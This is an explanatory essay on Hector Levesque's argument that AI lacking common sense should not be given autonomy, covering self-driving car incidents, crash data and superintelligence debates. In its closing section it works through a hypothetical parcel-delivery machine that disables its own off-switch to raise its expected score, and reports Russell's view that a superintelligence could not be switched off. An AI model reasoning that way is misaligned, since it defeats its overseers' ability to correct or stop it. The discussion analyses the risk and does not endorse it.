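# Hector Levesque on the dangers of autonomous AI without common sense

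## What Levesque means by common sense, and his example of rare events

Hector Levesque (born 1951) is a Canadian computer scientist, retired from the University of Toronto, who thinks the public worries about the wrong property of artificial intelligence (AI). He worries most about giving autonomy, the authority to act without a person approving each step or standing by to take over, to machines that lack common sense. The more usual fear is of superintelligence, a machine that far surpasses people in nearly all intellectual tasks. Levesque's warning rests on his account of what common sense is and why training on data fails to supply it.

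Levesque took all three of his degrees at Toronto, worked for a few years at the Fairchild AI laboratory in Palo Alto, and returned in 1984 to join the faculty, according to *Hector Levesque*, a profile from the Canadian computer science association, CS-CAN | INFOCAN. His field is knowledge representation, which means storing what a system knows as symbols that it can reason with and that shape what it does. The International Joint Conferences on Artificial Intelligence gave him their Computers and Thought Award for young scientists in 1985 and their Research Excellence award in 2013. The second award was for work that included robots that reason, theories of belief, and ways to keep automated reasoning from taking impossibly long, according to IJCAI (2013). After retiring in 2014, he published two books for general readers, *Common Sense, the Turing Test, and the Quest for Real AI* (2017)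 and, with his long-time collaborator Ronald Brachman, *Machines like Us* (2022).

Danger is a late theme in Levesque's work. In his 2013 lecture, published as Levesque (2014), *On Our Best Behaviour*, he asks what we can learn about intelligence from a machine that answers questions by superficial tricks, and the abstract doesn't mention risk. Furbach's *Interview with Professor Hector Levesque, University of Toronto* (2019) doesn't mention it either, although Levesque's 2017 book was already out.

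### Two programmes for AI

In his 2017 book, Levesque calls the dominant kind of AI adaptive machine learning, or AML. An AML system gets its skill by training on large amounts of data. For instance, it learns to read handwritten digits by finding the patterns that distinguish them in a great many samples, without anyone pointing those patterns out.

He contrasts this with the programme of John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, who presented a paper called "Programs with Common Sense" in 1958. McCarthy wanted a program that people could simply tell things. He defined a program as having common sense if it worked out for itself a wide enough range of the immediate consequences of what it was told and what it already knew. According to *Back To The Real AI*, Marshall's review of the book, Levesque holds that researchers largely abandoned this aim around 1990 for different and easier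 problems. Levesque grants that AML is useful and does not call it a failure. Richmond (2021), in a review of *Common Sense, the Turing Test, and the Quest for Real AI*, quotes him describing the change as "more like a shift in subject matter".

Researchers left behind the study of knowledge and its use. *Real and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a review of the book, highlights its definition of intelligent behavior, which is that people act intelligently by "making effective use of what they know to get what they want". The definition emphasizes use, since someone who knows that the shop shuts at six but sets out for it at seven gains nothing from that knowledge.

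How could a machine use what it knows? Levesque adopts an answer from the philosopher Brian Smith, the knowledge representation hypothesis, whose ancestry he traces to Leibniz's idea that one could calculate with thoughts as one calculates with numbers. It has three steps:

1. The system stores a large body of knowledge as symbolic expressions.
2. It applies rules of some kind of logic to those expressions and derives new ones that nobody put there.
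3. Some of the new expressions concern what to do next, and the system acts on them.

A washed-out bridge is one of the departures from routine mentioned in Penguin Random House's description of *Common Sense, the Turing Test, and the Quest for Real AI*. A self-driving car might store the facts that its road crosses the river by this bridge, that cars cannot drive on water, and that there is another bridge a few miles upstream. When it detects that the bridge is gone, it can apply its rules to these facts, conclude that it must use the upstream bridge today, and turn round, even though it has never practised with missing bridges.

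The hypothesis requires that an outsider be able to read the stored structures as propositions the system believes, and that the structures themselves help to produce the behaviour. A car that merely acts as if it knew about bridges would not satisfy it. According to TechTalks' *How to solve AI's "common sense" problem* (2022), Brachman and Levesque's 2022 book divides the store into a world model for the present state of things and a conceptual model for the general categories things fall into.

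### Why a store of facts is not enough

In *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, a paper for a 2022 AI conference, Brachman and Levesque (2021) define common sense as the ability to use "ordinary, everyday, experiential knowledge" well in pursuing ordinary practical aims. This is close to the 2017 definition of intelligence, but it limits both the knowledge and the aims to ordinary ones. A chess program that deals only with the board and pieces doesn't need common sense, but it would need some if it had to treat a game as an event in a room, with an opponent who might fall ill halfway through.

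In Brachman and Levesque's account, people get through most of the day on routine, brushing their teeth or driving to work without much thought. When something odd interrupts the routine, they first turn to common sense, recalling something similar, adapting it quickly and carrying on. If that fails, they turn to slower analysis. Brachman and Levesque therefore place common sense somewhere between the automatic and laborious modes of thought that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman made famous. In the 2022 book they call it "reflexive thinking" and say that anything needing a sizeable mental effort no longer counts.

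A system without this fallback is brittle, meaning it fails badly just outside the situations it was built or trained for. The complaint dates from the expert systems of the 1980s, programs that held the rules of a specialty such as diagnosing infections. Brachman and Levesque think it applies equally to systems that learn from data, so they see brittleness as a fault of expertise in general, including the hand-written, symbolic kind that their own tradition produced.

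One remedy was to write down the obvious. Since the 1980s a project called Cyc, led by Doug Lenat, has collected millions of facts that everybody knows and no expert would think to mention, such as that people who die stay dead. By 2019 it also had more than 1,100 specialised modules for drawing conclusions from them. Brachman and Levesque regard the facts as valuable and the resulting system as a "fact calculator". A user picks the question and enters the premises, and the program produces an inference, sometimes a surprising one. In one demonstration, Lenat used it to draw inferences about *Romeo and Juliet*. But the user supplies the goals, the history and the reason for wanting to know. The program does not decide when to think about a matter, which of its millions of facts deserve attention, or when to give up and try something else. It also does nothing with the answer. Brachman and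 Levesque say that when one person tells another to use a little common sense, the request is for this kind of timely application of knowledge, not for trivia.

The objection is nearly as old as the programme. In the discussion of McCarthy's 1958 paper, extracts of which appear in *Foundations of scientific research (Foundations of Research Activities)* (2012), the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel asked how a machine with countless millions of facts in its memory would pick out the ones to reason from. Levesque, who spent his career on knowledge representation, conceded much of this in the 2019 interview, where he told Furbach that AI tends to overemphasise the knowledge a system must represent and neglect the procedures that will work on it. His concession means that the alternative to AML he recommends did not exist as a working system when he recommended it.

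### A trillion numbers

Levesque uses an example about averages to argue that training cannot fill the gap. The example comes from the seventh chapter of his 2017 book, and the magazine Nautilus printed it as *Common Sense, the Turing Test, and the Quest for Real AI* (2017). He begins with what he calls an engineering strategy, which is to handle the most common cases first, then the slightly less common, and stop when the system copes with, say, 99.9 percent of them. This works for learning to walk, but he thinks it fails where events are long-tailed, meaning that the rare ones are so consequential that together they still matter a great deal.

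In Levesque's example, someone estimates the average of a trillion numbers by drawing from them at random, not knowing that it is 100,000. The first ten draws are 2, 1, 1, 54, 2, 1, 3, 1, 934 and 1. The average is 12 after five draws, and the 934 brings it to exactly 100 after ten. It stays near 100 until about the thousandth draw, when a million turns up and raises it to roughly 1,000. A million then comes up about once every thousand draws, so the average stays there. Near the millionth draw, a 10 billion raises it to about 10,000, where it remains through the billionth draw. The next number is 100 trillion, which raises the average to about 100,000.

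The pattern is easier to see when we list each size of number with its frequency. Each kind of number adds its size multiplied by its frequency to the average.

| Size of number | How often it occurs | What it adds to the average |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | Nearly every draw | About 100 |
| 1 million (10^6) | Once in 10^3 draws | 10^6 ÷ 10^3 = 1,000 |
| 10 billion (10^10) | Once in 10^6 draws | 10^10 ÷ 10^6 = 10,000 |
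| 100 trillion (10^14) | Once in 10^9 draws | 10^14 ÷ 10^9 = 100,000 |

From the millions onward, each step down the table makes a number a thousand times rarer and ten thousand times larger, so it adds ten times more to the average. The four contributions sum to 111,100, which Levesque rounds. All but about 100 of that comes from the rarest tenth of a percent of draws, which an engineer who stops at 99.9 percent ignores. Since only 1,000 of the trillion numbers are 100 trillion, a sampler has about a 37 percent chance of seeing none of them in a billion draws. A 95 percent chance of seeing at least one takes about three billion draws.

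Levesque then turns the numbers into deaths. Suppose a problem kills 36,000 people a year, roughly the toll of United States traffic in 2012, and a new technology might solve it. Each draw is now one simulated year with the technology in use. Most years bring well under 100 deaths, and 99.9 percent of years bring well under 10,000. One year in a thousand brings a million deaths, and one in a million brings 10 billion, which is everybody. Levesque imagines a level-headed person replying that a comet might hit the Earth too, and that the sensible course is to compare what one expects to happen with and without the technology. He calls this position not unreasonable. After a billion runs, the average is 10,000 deaths a year, which is fewer than 36,000, so the comparison favours using the technology. When the 100 trillion then turns up, the average rises to 100,000 and the comparison favours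 not using it.

Levesque admits that no technology could kill 100 trillion of anything and asks the reader to overlook this, but it matters more than he allows. If deaths are capped at 10 billion a year, the once-in-a-billion event adds 10 deaths to the yearly average instead of 100,000. The total is then about 11,000, and the technology still kills fewer people than traffic does. The remaining objection is the one-in-a-million chance, every year, that everyone dies. Plenty of people would reject the technology for that reason whatever the average, but they would be judging extinction to be worse than a large number of separate deaths, and no amount of sampling could settle that question of values. Levesque's warning about testing still holds, because a planner who ran only a few thousand simulations would very probably never see the run in which humanity ends.

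How much Levesque's example applies to a real technology depends on how fast harm grows as events become rarer. If events a thousand times rarer were only a hundred times more harmful, each line of the table would add a tenth as much as the line before, and the engineering strategy would work well. Levesque stipulates how fast harm grows in his example, but for driving or medicine someone would have to measure it.

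### From the arithmetic to a new mechanism

In Levesque's other example, a driver faces a rare event, a white-out in which snow hides everything beyond the windscreen. The habits of ordinary driving are useless because they respond to things the driver can no longer see, and persisting with them is disastrous. In Marshall's retelling, the driver begins to think instead, deciding it would be better to slow down and recalling a news story about a man caught in a white-out. Levesque doubts that more practice at ordinary driving produces this ability. He writes that "a completely new mechanism appears to be at work", one that draws on background knowledge.

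Levesque's argument makes a jump here that the example of the trillion numbers does not justify. The example shows that a sample can badly misjudge a long-tailed risk, whatever is being tested. A car that ran on stored symbols would face the same problem, since its makers would also have to find out by trial how often it kills people. Knowing what to do once caught in a white-out is a separate problem, and a better estimate of how often white-outs happen would not help the driver solve it.

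A white-out resembles fog, ice, and a dark road with the headlights off, but a number drawn from the collection gives no hint of what the undrawn numbers are like. Experiments are needed to show how far skill in familiar driving conditions carries over to the strange one. The excerpt ends with a condition, "If all of your expertise derives from sampling", and the argument depends almost entirely on how much that phrase covers.

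The white-out example shows the difficulty, because the driver is helped by a news story, which is an account of someone else's rare event. Levesque insists on the value of learning through language. People learn that lemons are yellow from lemons, but they learn that bears hibernate by reading it, and they look up how to keep a canary because trial and error would be cruel. In 2017 an AML system typically trained on examples of its own task. A language model trains on a vast written record that includes many accounts of white-outs, so its training data already contains much of the second-hand experience that Levesque had set apart from AML. Brachman answered in 2022 that such models internalise correlations without forming concepts. He was speaking of that year's models, and the same TechTalks article noted that the larger ones were already performing some tasks for which nobody had trained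 them.

The claim that only represented knowledge can deal with the unexpected is an empirical hypothesis, as its defenders acknowledge. Levesque presents it as a working hypothesis in the 2017 book, and Brachman told TechTalks that future work could disprove it. Their argument for it relies on the lack of an alternative. In 2017 Levesque called knowledge-based design "the only game in town" for explaining how people use what they know. Five years later he and Brachman looked for an alternative to the hypothesis and found "so far, none", a line Kautz (2023) quotes in a review of *Machines Like Us*. This argument is only as strong as the search for alternatives, and it fails if someone finds one.

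Their own candidate has well-known problems, some of which Levesque describes himself. Nobody knows which symbols to use. Classical logic, McCarthy's choice, allows far too many conclusions, since anything follows from a single contradiction in a set of beliefs. It also allows too few, since people assume that a lemon they cannot see is yellow, and no rule of deduction supports that assumption.

Henry Kautz, who comes from the same research tradition, raises the objection that matters most for rare events. In an example from the 2022 book, a driver waits at a red light that has not changed for five minutes. The light may be broken, in which case the driver should turn round and cross at the next junction. If it is the Fourth of July and the driver can hear a marching band, the street has probably closed for a parade, and the driver needs a route that avoids it. Brachman and Levesque would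 have a machine reach such explanations through knowledge of what is typical. Kautz objects that any surprise has an unlimited number of possible explanations, and that a machine without probabilities needs a separate rule to break every tie between them in every circumstance, so the number of rules becomes astronomical. He would use Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of what depends on what with probabilities attached. He counts these as knowledge representation in Leibniz's sense, so he disputes their algorithms but not the hypothesis.

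He adds a possibility that would weaken the contrast between the two programmes even more. Researchers are trying to establish when a trained neural network counts as performing inference over a structure of that kind. If they succeed, the network would itself be a scheme for representing knowledge, learned from data rather than written by hand. Levesque would then be right that coping with the unexpected requires represented knowledge, but wrong that training cannot produce it.

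## Self-driving cars and the warning about autonomy

Near the end of his 2017 book, Levesque is fairly confident that someone will one day build a computer with common sense, but he sees little demand for one, because the money goes to systems that cope with stable, normal circumstances. If this is the future of AI, he writes in a passage that Marshall quotes, we must be careful that such systems are not "given the autonomy appropriate only for agents of common sense". His warning is about what people allow these systems to do. A program that reads X-rays, for example, can be brittle without doing much harm if a doctor checks the result before anyone acts on it.

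*Real and Artificial Intelligence*, the 2018 reader's review, advises "Don't let cars self-drive" and offers the airliner's autopilot as a comparison. An autopilot does much of the flying, but it isn't autonomous, because the pilots monitor it and can override it at any moment. The advice and the comparison both appear in a parenthesis in the reviewer's own words, so the ban on self-driving cars may be the reviewer's inference and not Levesque's. The ban would fit his view, as the review reports it elsewhere, that reliability and predictability are essential and that AML neglects them in favour of getting most cases right.

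Supervision is harder in a car than in a cockpit. The partial automation now on sale, such as Ford's BlueCruise, requires the driver to stay alert and be ready to take over at all times. According to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an announcement from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, supervising such a system is monotonous, which wears down attention, and many drivers trust it too much. Pilots train for the job, and at cruising height they usually have more than a second or two to react. A car with a bored person behind the wheel technically follows the advice, but it may have nobody with common sense in charge when it matters.

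### The rule of 2022

Five years later, Brachman and Levesque turned the warning into a rule, writing that "no system that purports to be autonomous should be deployed without common sense". Self-driving cars were their main example of brittleness outside the laboratory. They made the point to a wider public in *We Can’t Trust AI Until It Learns Some Common Sense* (2022), an article about relying on such cars.

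The 2022 sentence is stricter than the 2017 call for care, with no exception even for a machine that could do little damage. Brachman has since narrowed the claim, saying in TechTarget's *How common is commonsense AI?* that common sense really matters where a system runs without direct human oversight and could cause harm. He counts financial losses and misunderstandings as harm, as well as injuries. He contrasts such systems with the tethered robots that search earthquake rubble, whose operators see what the robots see and control them, and so can supply the common sense.

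According to Penguin Random House's summary of the 2022 book, an autonomous machine must have reasons for what it does and be able to accept advice if it is to be trustworthy. Both requirements depend on common sense.

Brachman and Levesque use "reason" to mean something that produces the behaviour, not an explanation that engineers piece together afterwards. In TechTarget's *The need for common sense in AI systems*, Levesque says that a system must do more than recite the right principles when asked, and that the principles have to "actually guide the behavior". If a car brakes because a ball has rolled into the road and children tend to run after balls, it has a reason in this sense, and the reason consists of ordinary knowledge about balls and children. A machine that lacks this knowledge, or cannot apply it in time, cannot act for that reason.

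Brachman gives small examples of advice, such as a warning that the light at a certain junction is quirky. To use the warning, a machine has to find its existing beliefs about that light and change them without disturbing the rest. In a question-and-answer session, the Institute for Experiential AI's *Giving AI Some Common Sense* (2024), he said it was hard to see how the neural networks of the time could isolate a single belief in this way, though he did not rule it out for later ones. Advice also leaves much unsaid. Acharya's *Giving AI Some Common Sense* (2024), a doctoral student's summary of Brachman's lecture, gives the example of telling a machine not to drive through a neighbourhood after the bridge closes. The machine has to work out which bridge the speaker means, and that the advice probably lapses when the bridge reopens.

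### The traffic light and the squirrel

The 2022 book's example of a red light that never changes also shows what happens when a machine has no reasons for what it does and cannot take advice. A fully autonomous car, sent out to fetch groceries, drives better than its owner but waits at the light indefinitely. Its skill at following lanes, avoiding obstacles and calculating routes does not help it work out that the light is broken. If its reason for stopping at red lights were to let other traffic cross safely, it could infer that a light that never changes no longer serves that purpose. A car that took advice could also learn from a passer-by that the light had been broken since the morning.

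In his TechTarget interview, Brachman describes another example Levesque likes to use, in which a squirrel comes to the side of the road holding a thimble. A driver sees at once that this is funny and harmless, and drives on. Hardly anyone will ever see such a squirrel, but Brachman thinks that people driving to work see something they have never seen before almost every day. No manufacturer could list all these oddities in advance.

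The squirrel is a weaker example than the traffic light, because a car could treat it as an ordinary small animal, ignore the irrelevant thimble and still behave perfectly well. But a car that ignores whatever it does not recognise will sooner or later ignore something important, and it may need the very knowledge it lacks to tell which details matter.

Stephen Downes, who writes about learning and technology, thinks it is a myth that a self-driving car needs the core knowledge people are supposed to share. In his example, human common sense tells a driver to plough through a pile of leaves that hides a tree trunk. He expects cars to learn a very different kind of common sense. If he is right, how a car thinks matters less than how often it hurts someone, and there is now a fair amount of evidence about that.

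### Cruise and the San Francisco power cut

In August 2023, California regulators approved two companies, Cruise and Waymo, to operate self-driving taxis in San Francisco. That October, a car struck a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi did not detect that someone was caught in its wheels and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet, according to TechTarget. Cruise recalled its entire fleet.

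The accident comes close to what Levesque had warned about. Few cars will ever have a pedestrian thrown in front of them, but the taxi then needed knowledge that everybody has. A person who was just in front of the car and has disappeared from view may be underneath it. A driver who realised this would keep the car still until somebody had looked. But this is only one accident, and Cruise did not publish its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate its crash rate.

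Waymo's best-known failure was much milder. On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across about a third of the city. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that it affected 130,000 customers at one point. Waymo taxis stopped where they were or pulled over with hazard lights on, and the company suspended the service until Sunday evening, as Fortune (2025) reported. The Drive quotes a passenger who waited several minutes, phoned customer support, and got out and walked. The passenger guessed that so many people were crossing the street that the car "just didn't know what to do".

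Waymo had foreseen dark traffic lights, although the incident resembles the grocery car example. Its cars treat them as four-way stops, where drivers take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that Saturday, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). A car may also request confirmation of its choice from staff, a precaution Waymo introduced in its early days. The procedure had worked in smaller outages, but this power cut produced so many requests that a backlog formed, and some cars added to the congestion while they waited for an answer.

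Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 cars each ask for help once an hour and that each answer takes 30 seconds. Ten staff can keep up. If the traffic lights then fail everywhere and each car asks every five minutes, the work needs 100 people, and the ten on duty can answer only a tenth of the requests. Each request is sensible, but together they overwhelm the staff because they all arrive in the same hour for the same reason. A company could watch its cars deal with isolated broken lights for years without discovering this problem.

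Waymo's remedy was close to what Brachman calls advice. The company announced an update to give its cars more information about regional power outages, so that they would cross dark junctions more decisively. A human driver can get that information from the radio or by noticing that the shops are dark too, but the cars depended on engineers to supply it.

### The crash record

Neither episode shows how driverless cars compare with human drivers over millions of ordinary miles. Eric Teoh and colleagues at IIHS published the newest independent comparison in July 2026, using crashes from 2021 to 2024. They took the reports that companies must file with the federal regulator, removed duplicates and incidents that were not really crashes, and judged case by case whether a reasonable person would have told the police. Of 736 crashes on public roads with the automation switched on, about 22 percent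 met that standard.

Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver, which covered about 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same places had 900,509 police-reported crashes in about 222 billion miles, according to Collision Repair Mag. Waymo's overall crash rate was 68 percent lower, and its injury crash rate was 81 percent lower. The advantage was 76 percent in Phoenix, 71 percent in Los Angeles and 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4 percent higher, but its cars had driven only about 555,000 miles there, too few for a reliable comparison.

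Waymo's own researchers have made similar comparisons. The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million miles and sorted crashes into eleven types. Waymo applies the same methods in a running tally, which had reached 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026. Waymo adjusts the human crash rates to reflect the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

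| Outcome | Driverless, per million miles | Human, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reportable crash (IIHS, 2021–2024) | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle (Waymo, to June 2026) | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury (Waymo, to June 2026) | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death (Waymo, to June 2026) | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

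Three of the four rows come from a company with an interest in the result, but it publishes its data for others to check, and the independent study had similar findings. In the last row, Waymo's cars had about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The independent study may understate the self-driving cars' advantage, since people fail to report about half of all crashes.

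These figures are a problem for the 2022 rule, which would have kept Waymo's cars off the road. The company estimates that human drivers covering the same miles would have had 841 more crashes with injuries. Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state road-safety officials, complains in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people have expected driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. Human drivers have common sense, but some still drink, text and fall asleep at the wheel. A pedestrian has good reason to care more about the chance of being hit than about how the car makes decisions.

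Brachman could reply that people's mistakes are at least fairly predictable, so others can judge how far to trust them. That is a real advantage, but it would have to be very large to outweigh four-fifths of the injury crashes.

A more serious limitation is the range of roads and weather in the comparison. The IIHS study leaves out freeways, and Waymo says that the cities in its tally get no appreciable snow, so the evidence doesn't cover Levesque's main driving example, the white-out. The figures show that a car without human-like common sense can be much safer than human drivers on the streets where its maker has chosen to run it.

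### What mileage can prove

Deaths are harder to compare than injuries because they are much rarer. Suppose fatal crashes happen independently at a steady rate of *r* per mile. The chance of driving *n* miles without one is then e^(−*rn*). If a car drives *n* miles without a fatal crash, we can reject, with 95 percent confidence, any rate that would make this chance less than 5 percent. Setting e^(−*rn*) equal to 0.05 gives *rn* = ln 20, or about 3, so the highest rate we cannot reject is about 3/*n*.

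RAND, an American research institute, made this calculation in 2016, when the human rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. For 3/*n* to fall to that level, *n* must be about 275 million miles. Waymo's total was just short of that in June 2026, and the company says its cars now drive more than 4 million miles a week, so they should have passed 275 million in early July.

But the 3/*n* limit applies only to a record without deaths. In August 2026, a man in Dallas died after a car knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026). A comparison that counts every crash, whoever caused it, has to include this one. With one fatal crash, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n* and the required distance to about 435 million miles, which adds 40 weeks of driving at the present pace. Waymo says that it has not driven enough to judge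 deaths separately. It also pools miles from many versions of its software, so even a long record comes partly from versions no longer in use.

A defender of Levesque can question the assumption that crashes are independent. Cars in a fleet share software, so they can all make the same mistake at once, whereas human drivers make their mistakes separately. The average may then depend on an event that the sample is unlikely to contain, as in Levesque's example of the trillion numbers.

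Suppose a fleet drives 208 million miles a year, roughly Waymo's present pace. Human drivers would kill two or three people over that distance. The fleet normally kills nobody, but about once in twenty years a software fault kills 100 people in a day. That averages five deaths a year, about twice the human toll. Yet the fleet would have a 94 percent chance of completing 275 million miles without a death. The 3/*n* limit still holds for the number of fatal events, but each event here kills 100 people.

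The power cut shows that a whole fleet can have the same problem within the same hour. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the scale of the disruption concerning in a second report by Fortune (2025), which noted that these cars generally stop when they are unsure. Stopping usually delays people, although a stopped car can also block an ambulance. A mass killing would require many cars to be confidently wrong at the same time. Waymo's cars have made some confident errors, such as failing to stop for school buses, one of several lapses listed in a comment from Stanford CIS.

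Shared software also has an advantage, since a company can correct every car with one update, whereas each new driver has to learn about ice separately. Nobody has good figures for how these effects balance. The possibility that many cars will fail in the same way is a reason not to treat a low crash rate as proof of safety, but it does not show that the cars are more dangerous than human drivers.

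### Remote help as limited autonomy

Waymo says its cars can use remote assistance to request context from a human agent in challenging or uncommon situations, and that this is part of the reason it has been able to expand safely. It also cites an outside audit to support its view that the cars are still autonomous. That may be right by the industry's definition. But remote assistance matters to Levesque's argument because he thought uncommon situations required common sense, and Waymo passes some of them to people.

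The crash figures therefore measure how the cars perform with human helpers on streets the company chose, not how they would perform if nobody answered their requests for help. Levesque could accept every number in the table and still hold that a machine without common sense needs a person available to help.

Even so, remote help gives people less control than pilots have over an autopilot. Pilots watch throughout the flight and decide when to step in. A Waymo car requests help itself, and only for difficulties it has detected. The Cruise taxi did not detect the person under its wheels, so a remote helper waiting for a request could not have helped. During the power cut, the cars did send requests, but staff could not answer them quickly enough.

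Remote assistance is a kind of limited autonomy, but it relies on the machine to recognise unusual situations, which is where Levesque trusts it least. A company that followed his advice strictly would have people watching the cars all the time. Waymo's response to the power cut will presumably reduce human involvement instead, because cars that cross dark junctions more decisively should ask for help less often.

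## Superintelligence built by accident, and the case for worrying about it

Levesque published his 2017 book soon after several famous people had warned about far more capable machines. In 2014 and 2015 the physicist Stephen Hawking, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates raised the possibility that superhuman AI would wipe out humanity. Ben Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, thinks that a 2014 book of the same name by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom helped to alarm them. Gates was still alarmed in October 2026, when he called AI "the most dangerous weapon of all time", according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026).

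Levesque's answer, as two reviewers report it, consists of four separate claims:

1. Nobody will build a superintelligent machine by accident. In a line that *Real and Artificial Intelligence* quotes, he says it would be "like inadvertently putting a man on the moon".
2. Hardly anyone wants AI with common sense. Marshall gives this as Levesque's main reason for thinking that such AI is far off.
3. The danger of a machine taking control is overblown, and people shouldn't rank it with pollution or overpopulation. This comes from the 2018 reader's review.
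4. The real risk is autonomy, which people can carefully control. This also comes from the 2018 review.

Someone could accept any of these and reject the rest. For instance, a person might agree that nobody will build superintelligence by accident and still expect a company to build it on purpose.

### A wrong objective without malice

The fear Levesque was answering often sounds like one of wicked robots. Marshall quotes him describing a technology that "could decide for itself to misbehave". Bostrom's argument doesn't require machines to be wicked, and it rests on two theses.

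The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), illustrates it with a self-driving car. Making the car a better driver will not make it start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17. Similarly, a machine could become extremely intelligent and still do nothing but maximise the number of paper clips.

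Bostrom's other thesis is that most final goals give a machine reason to take the same intermediate steps, such as gaining resources and avoiding being switched off. For example, a machine might score 1 if it delivers a parcel and 0 if it doesn't. If there is a 10 percent chance that someone will switch it off on the way, and nothing else can go wrong, its expected score is 0.90. If it first disables the switch, and doing so carries a 1 percent chance of ruining the delivery, its expected score is 0.99. A machine that picks the option with the higher expected score will disable the switch, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving.

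Russell blames what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people specify a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. People can't write down everything they care about, so the objective always leaves something out, and a powerful enough machine may sacrifice whatever is missing. He gives a present-day example, the social-media algorithm that learned to get more clicks by changing what its users prefer. He thinks people who propose to switch off a superintelligent machine underestimate it, and writes that they could no more do that than beat the Go program AlphaGo "just by putting stones on the right squares".

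In *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, Yorick Wilks (2019) objects that Bostrom never explains where a superintelligence would get values hostile to people, or why it would keep the same goals forever when people change theirs. He suggests that it might admire humanity as believers have admired their creators. But the parcel machine could do harm without being hostile. It also has a reason to keep its goal of delivering parcels, because it would deliver fewer if it gave up that goal.

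Goertzel, who was trying to build general AI himself, makes a better objection. He thinks Bostrom treats the dangers of reward-maximising machines as dangers of AI in general, and shows that a catastrophe is possible but then writes as if it were likely. The orthogonality thesis allows for a brilliant machine with a terrible goal, but it doesn't establish how often training would produce one.

### Too little understanding or too much competence

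Levesque, Bostrom and Russell agree that a machine doesn't need malice to be dangerous, and that it does damage by acting when no one can stop it. They disagree about what would make it safer. If engineers greatly improved a machine's grasp of everyday life and changed nothing else, Levesque would expect the risk to fall, because the machine would cope better with surprises. Bostrom and Russell would expect the risk to rise if the machine's objective were wrong, because the machine could now predict how people would try to stop it.

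Both can be right about different machines. A car that keeps driving with a person under its wheels needs more understanding, but the parcel machine already understands its situation well enough, and more understanding would help it find the switch.

The word "autonomy" also has two senses here, which Michael Wheeler distinguishes in his philosophical chapter *Autonomy*. In the demanding sense, an autonomous agent arrives at its own plan of life and revises it in light of experience. In the mild sense, a machine is autonomous if people have left it in control of some task, such as driving a car. Wheeler thinks a hostile superintelligence would need the demanding kind, but he finds the mild kind arguably more pressing because machines that have it already exist. Levesque's warning concerns the mild kind too.

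Russell's argument doesn't fit neatly into Wheeler's division. People supply his machine's final goal, and the machine chooses only the steps towards it, but one of those steps may be to stop people from interfering. The machine therefore doesn't need a life-plan to be dangerous, and mild autonomy over a broad enough task would suffice. Showing that no machine can truly set its own goals would answer the fear as films present it, but not Russell's argument.

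### The moon landing was deliberate

Levesque's moon comparison is persuasive for a machine that people design piece by piece, as he would design a store of knowledge and the rules for using it. Nobody builds something that complicated by accident. The comparison fits trained systems less well, because their developers choose the data and the training procedure and then find out what the result can do, which is sometimes more than they planned. Evolution also produced human intelligence without aiming at it, though it took billions of years.

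An older argument is that people might design only the first machine in a series. According to the *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of AI, the statistician I. J. Good pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. A machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design better machines, and he expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. The people who built the first machine would have done so on purpose, but they might have had no clear idea what its successors would be like.

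The larger weakness of the comparison is that people did reach the moon, because a government decided to and paid for it. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) noted that by April 2025 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted artificial general intelligence within five years. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said the company was aiming for "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". Levesque's claim about accidents may be true, but it is no longer very reassuring if companies are trying to build superintelligence deliberately.

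His claim about demand has aged worse. The 2018 review reports his observation that chess players use programs for practice and advice but don't treat them as competitors, because they are interested in playing other people. A company that needs its accounts done, by contrast, would usually be happy if nobody had to do them, and it will pay for a machine that does the whole job. Levesque could reply that companies are buying skill and not common sense, which may be true, but it doesn't help his case against worrying, because a machine could be dangerous without matching people at everything. Russell makes this point with chimpanzees, which probably have better short-term memories than people but survive only because people let them.

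### Two readings of 2026

Forecasters disagree about how soon anyone could build superintelligence on purpose. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, now thinks a decisive step, the "superhuman AI researcher", will probably come in 2027. All the forecasters in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) expect this unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. A superhuman AI researcher is roughly one that a company would rather have, with no human researchers, than the best human researchers in the world without AI. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Until recently, even the most bullish of them gave only a 50 percent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

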